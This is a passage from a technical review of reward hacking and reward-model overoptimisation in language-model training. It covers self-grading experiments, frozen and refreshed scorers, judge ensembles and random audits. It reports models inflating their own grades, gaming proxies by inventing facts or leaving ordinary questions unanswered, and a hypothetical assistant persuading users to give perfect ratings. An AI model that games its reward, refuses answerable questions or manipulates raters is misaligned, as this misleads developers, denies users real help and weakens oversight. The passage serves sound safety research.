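If helping earns at most 0.6, for example, an agent that helps even once earns at least 0.4 less, however far ahead it plans.

The lemma depends heavily on its assumptions. Metoyer's reset button doesn't satisfy the first one, because pressing it earns almost nothing once the needs are near zero. The lemma also describes the best policy, which training may not find, and it doesn't imply that the agent will neglect its task. When a model's own grade is its reward, any answer it grades 1 earns full reward, so the reward favours neither good answers nor bad ones.

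To see what happens in practice, Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three conditions:

- In Control, an external measure of accuracy supplied the reward.
- In Honest, the model answered and then graded its answer, but the reward still came from the external measure.
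- In Selfgrade, the model answered and graded in the same way, and its grade was the reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarisation in Selfgrade and 0.55 in Honest. On film reviews, it was about 0.20 in Selfgrade. In Honest, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic. Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summarisation because an ambiguous task makes honest reward uncertain, so a guaranteed reward of 1 is more attractive. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right. This is consistent with the lemma, which doesn't require a model to abandon its task.

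Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.55 comes from making the grade the reward. Decoupling removed that part of the inflation and kept the reward tied to the task. The grade didn't affect the reward in Honest, so the remaining 0.55 isn't evidence of manipulation. Training in Honest reinforced the answer and the grade together based on the answer's quality, so it never rewarded accurate grading. Part of the gap may also come from the accuracy measure, ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words gets a low score. Either way, a developer who relied on these grades would badly overestimate the model.

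Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades anyway. This remains untested, because their experiment gave the models no reason to inflate grades except reward. But if developers chose training data by grade, inflation could spread even among models without that awareness, since the selection would favour whatever produces high grades.

A reward computed from a model's internal state is even closer to the model than a grade the model writes. Such rewards often help early in training, but *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) report that performance later collapses with most of them.

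### Training against a frozen scorer

A frozen reward model with its own parameters prevents this kind of self-grading, but the agent can still exploit the model's errors. Researchers have measured the extent of this exploitation. They use the term "overoptimisation" for training that keeps raising a learned score after true quality has stopped improving.

The standard experiment is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments of pairs of replies. They then froze each proxy, trained a language model to score well on it, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's replies.

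They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same replies. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the gain in gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how fast true quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With best-of-n, where developers draw many replies and keep the one with the highest score, the curve is instead $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, which returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak.

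Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 10.3 and raises it from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Gao and colleagues name two limits that matter for welfare signals. Their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so the curves may not hold for models that can. The experiment also treats the gold score as the truth, so it measures the gap between a learned scorer and its labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. If people overrate flattery, a scorer that copies their ratings perfectly will overrate it too.

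### What recent measurements add

Later work asks how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simplified model, in which the best achievable gain grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving further from the starting model brings no more improvement and risks overoptimisation. They tested the part of the formula that depends on data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. It fitted well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about equally well. Under this formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

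These experiments used best-of-n and a closely related method instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to find each peak, and a developer working with real people doesn't have that score.

How much of the gain is real depends on the setup. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models by reinforcement learning against frozen proxies and compared the gains in proxy and gold score:

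$$\text{share not backed by quality} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. The gold score levelled off instead of falling. They attribute this to a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a worse outcome for scorers that work from written checklists. In medical training, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

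Penalizing a model for moving away from its starting point doesn't fully stop the gaming either. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model close to its starting point during earlier training on stored data can even amplify reward hacking when the model later trains on live feedback.

Wang and colleagues also show which errors training exploits. They tested two proxies of about equal accuracy, built on the open models Qwen and Llama. Neither could check facts, but the Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama proxy favored signs of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up. Models trained against the Qwen proxy invented details in 97–100% of questions about studies, laws and companies that didn't exist. Models trained against the Llama proxy left 67% or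 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model.

Agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion didn't become more common. Both proxies scored such replies about the same as other replies, even though the gold score was much lower. So training makes an error more common when the proxy scores it higher, but the error can persist at the same rate if the proxy doesn't penalize it. Developers could therefore learn a lot before training by checking which kinds of bad reply a frozen scorer rates above other replies.

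Using a proxy from a different model family than the policy helped much less than training the proxy on more data. Proxies scored outputs from their own family higher by a small, fixed amount, but training did not exploit same-family proxies any more effectively. In best-of-64 selection, the share of the gain in proxy score that did not reflect better quality fell from 42% to 17% with proxies trained on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000.

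### Adding more scorers

If different scorers make different mistakes, a reply that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They tried taking the lowest of the five scores, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

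$$R = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i} R_i - \lambda\,\text{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_5)$$

With best-of-n, neither rule produced any overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, both reduced it, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably hurt performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. Ensembles of reward models did better than single ones, especially when the members differed in pretraining and not only in final training. But some errors remained because every member shared them. Models trained for summary quality became too wordy, and models trained for helpfulness overused formulaic layouts.

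Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why. Suppose $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$. The error in their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Adding judges shrinks the first term but not the correlation. In one test, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that the others share.

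Disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates flattery by 0.4, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if flattery really were 0.4 better. Neither penalizing disagreement nor taking the lowest score can correct for this, because only evidence from outside the group can expose the error.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six ways of using five judges to choose among 32 answers to maths problems. None was clearly better than a plain average at picking correct answers. Averaging all five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using one, and it reduced the overestimate of quality by more. Conservative rules can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model with the lower of two proxy scores, its replies grew much longer and beat the starting model's in 61% of comparisons, compared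 with 67% after training on a single proxy.

Welfare measures with different weaknesses, such as a mood rating, a later question about regret and an outside assessment, would share fewer errors than several proxies trained on the same survey.

### Freezing or refreshing?

Developers can also correct a scorer by collecting ratings of the policy's latest replies and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, each with a new scorer, the gold score should rise by

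$$\beta\, d \log k$$

This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round. Refreshing reduces only the damage that $\beta$ describes, which comes mostly from replies unlike those in the scorer's training data. It does not correct errors present from the start.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four such rounds with small models. Overoptimisation decreased, but the gains levelled off after three rounds and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. The best approach was to train each new scorer on all the data so far and restart the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had overoptimised.

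A refreshed scorer may last longer if it learns from more information. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored a scorer's agreement with an expert model. When the scorer had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, overoptimisation returned within 200 training steps every time. A scorer that also learned from the expert's written comments resisted overoptimisation better.

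Wolf and colleagues used a fixed gold model to label the replies, so the policy couldn't influence the labels except by writing better or worse replies. A wellbeing assistant talks to the people who supply its labels. Here is an invented example, in which the scorer learned from users' early ratings:

| Behaviour | True wellbeing | Frozen scorer | Refreshed scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
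| A new style of flattery | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Persuading users to answer "1.0" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The frozen scorer overrates the new flattery because its training data contains nothing similar. Fresh ratings correct this, since users have tired of the flattery. But they also include perfect scores from users the assistant has persuaded, so the refreshed scorer learns to favour persuasion. Both scorers rank helping second. The assistant doesn't have to plan this. A few persuasive conversations could be enough to shift the new scorer this way, and it would then reinforce the behaviour.

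Freezing the scorer therefore protects against feedback tampering, but the agent can still exploit the scorer's errors. Updating the scorer can correct those errors, but it lets the agent influence the scorer's training data. The best practices from Wolf and colleagues' experiment, restarting the policy and keeping all the old data, would help only partly. Restarting the policy would remove a persuasive habit from the assistant, but the old data would still include the ratings that the habit had corrupted.

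Developers could collect new ratings from people who have never talked to the assistant. These raters would be harder to influence, but they would be judging how helpful a conversation looks rather than reporting how they feel.

Random checks are another compromise. Wang and colleagues kept their proxy frozen but replaced its score with the gold score on a random sample of replies, and subtracted a penalty when the proxy score exceeded the gold score by more than a set margin. Checking 20% of replies with a small penalty raised the win rate against the starting model from 67% to 71%. Checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large barely changed the win rate, partly because a few heavily penalized replies dominated the updates.

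They also tried checking only the replies on which two proxies disagreed strongly. This was about as efficient per check, but there was weak evidence that replies built up slightly just below the level of disagreement that triggered a check. Random checks avoid this problem because they have no threshold to stay under. All of these checks relied on a gold model that the policy couldn't affect. For a wellbeing assistant, checks would have to come from a similarly protected source, such as an independent assessor.

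### What each kind of separation blocks

Separation can mean giving the scorer its own parameters, blocking gradients between scorer and policy, or keeping the score out of the agent's causal reach. The experiments combine these differently:

| Experiment | Scorer has separate parameters | No gradients from scorer to policy | Agent can't directly set or alter the score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
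| Africa and Ting, grade is the reward | no | yes | no | Grades exceed accuracy by 0.92 on summaries |
| Africa and Ting, external reward, grade ignored | yes | yes | yes | Reward tracks accuracy, but grades are still 0.55 too high on summaries |
| Metoyer, reset button | yes | yes | no | Agents solve the DoorKey task in 2 of 80 runs |
| Wang and colleagues, frozen proxy | yes | yes | yes | 41–66% of the gain in score isn't backed by quality |

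Keeping the scorer's parameters separate stops the policy's training from making the scorer more generous, but a policy, or an identity core like Pedrielli's, can still exploit the scorer's errors. Removing the separate reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train a language model directly on preference data.

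Blocking gradients from the scorer keeps the policy from using them to raise its score. But the language models that Gao, Wang and their colleagues trained had no such gradients and still found the scorer's errors by trying different outputs.

Keeping the score out of the agent's reach is the most effective protection against tampering. Where that isn't possible, decoupled approval can limit how much training reinforces tampering. Neither fixes a score that was wrong to begin with. Wang and colleagues' policies still learned to invent facts, even though they had no access to the scorer, its parameters or its training data.

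A signal of human welfare also can't be fully causally separated from the assistant, because a number the assistant couldn't affect would carry no information about whether it had helped. Engineers can lock the survey form and the stored data, but not the standards a person uses to answer.
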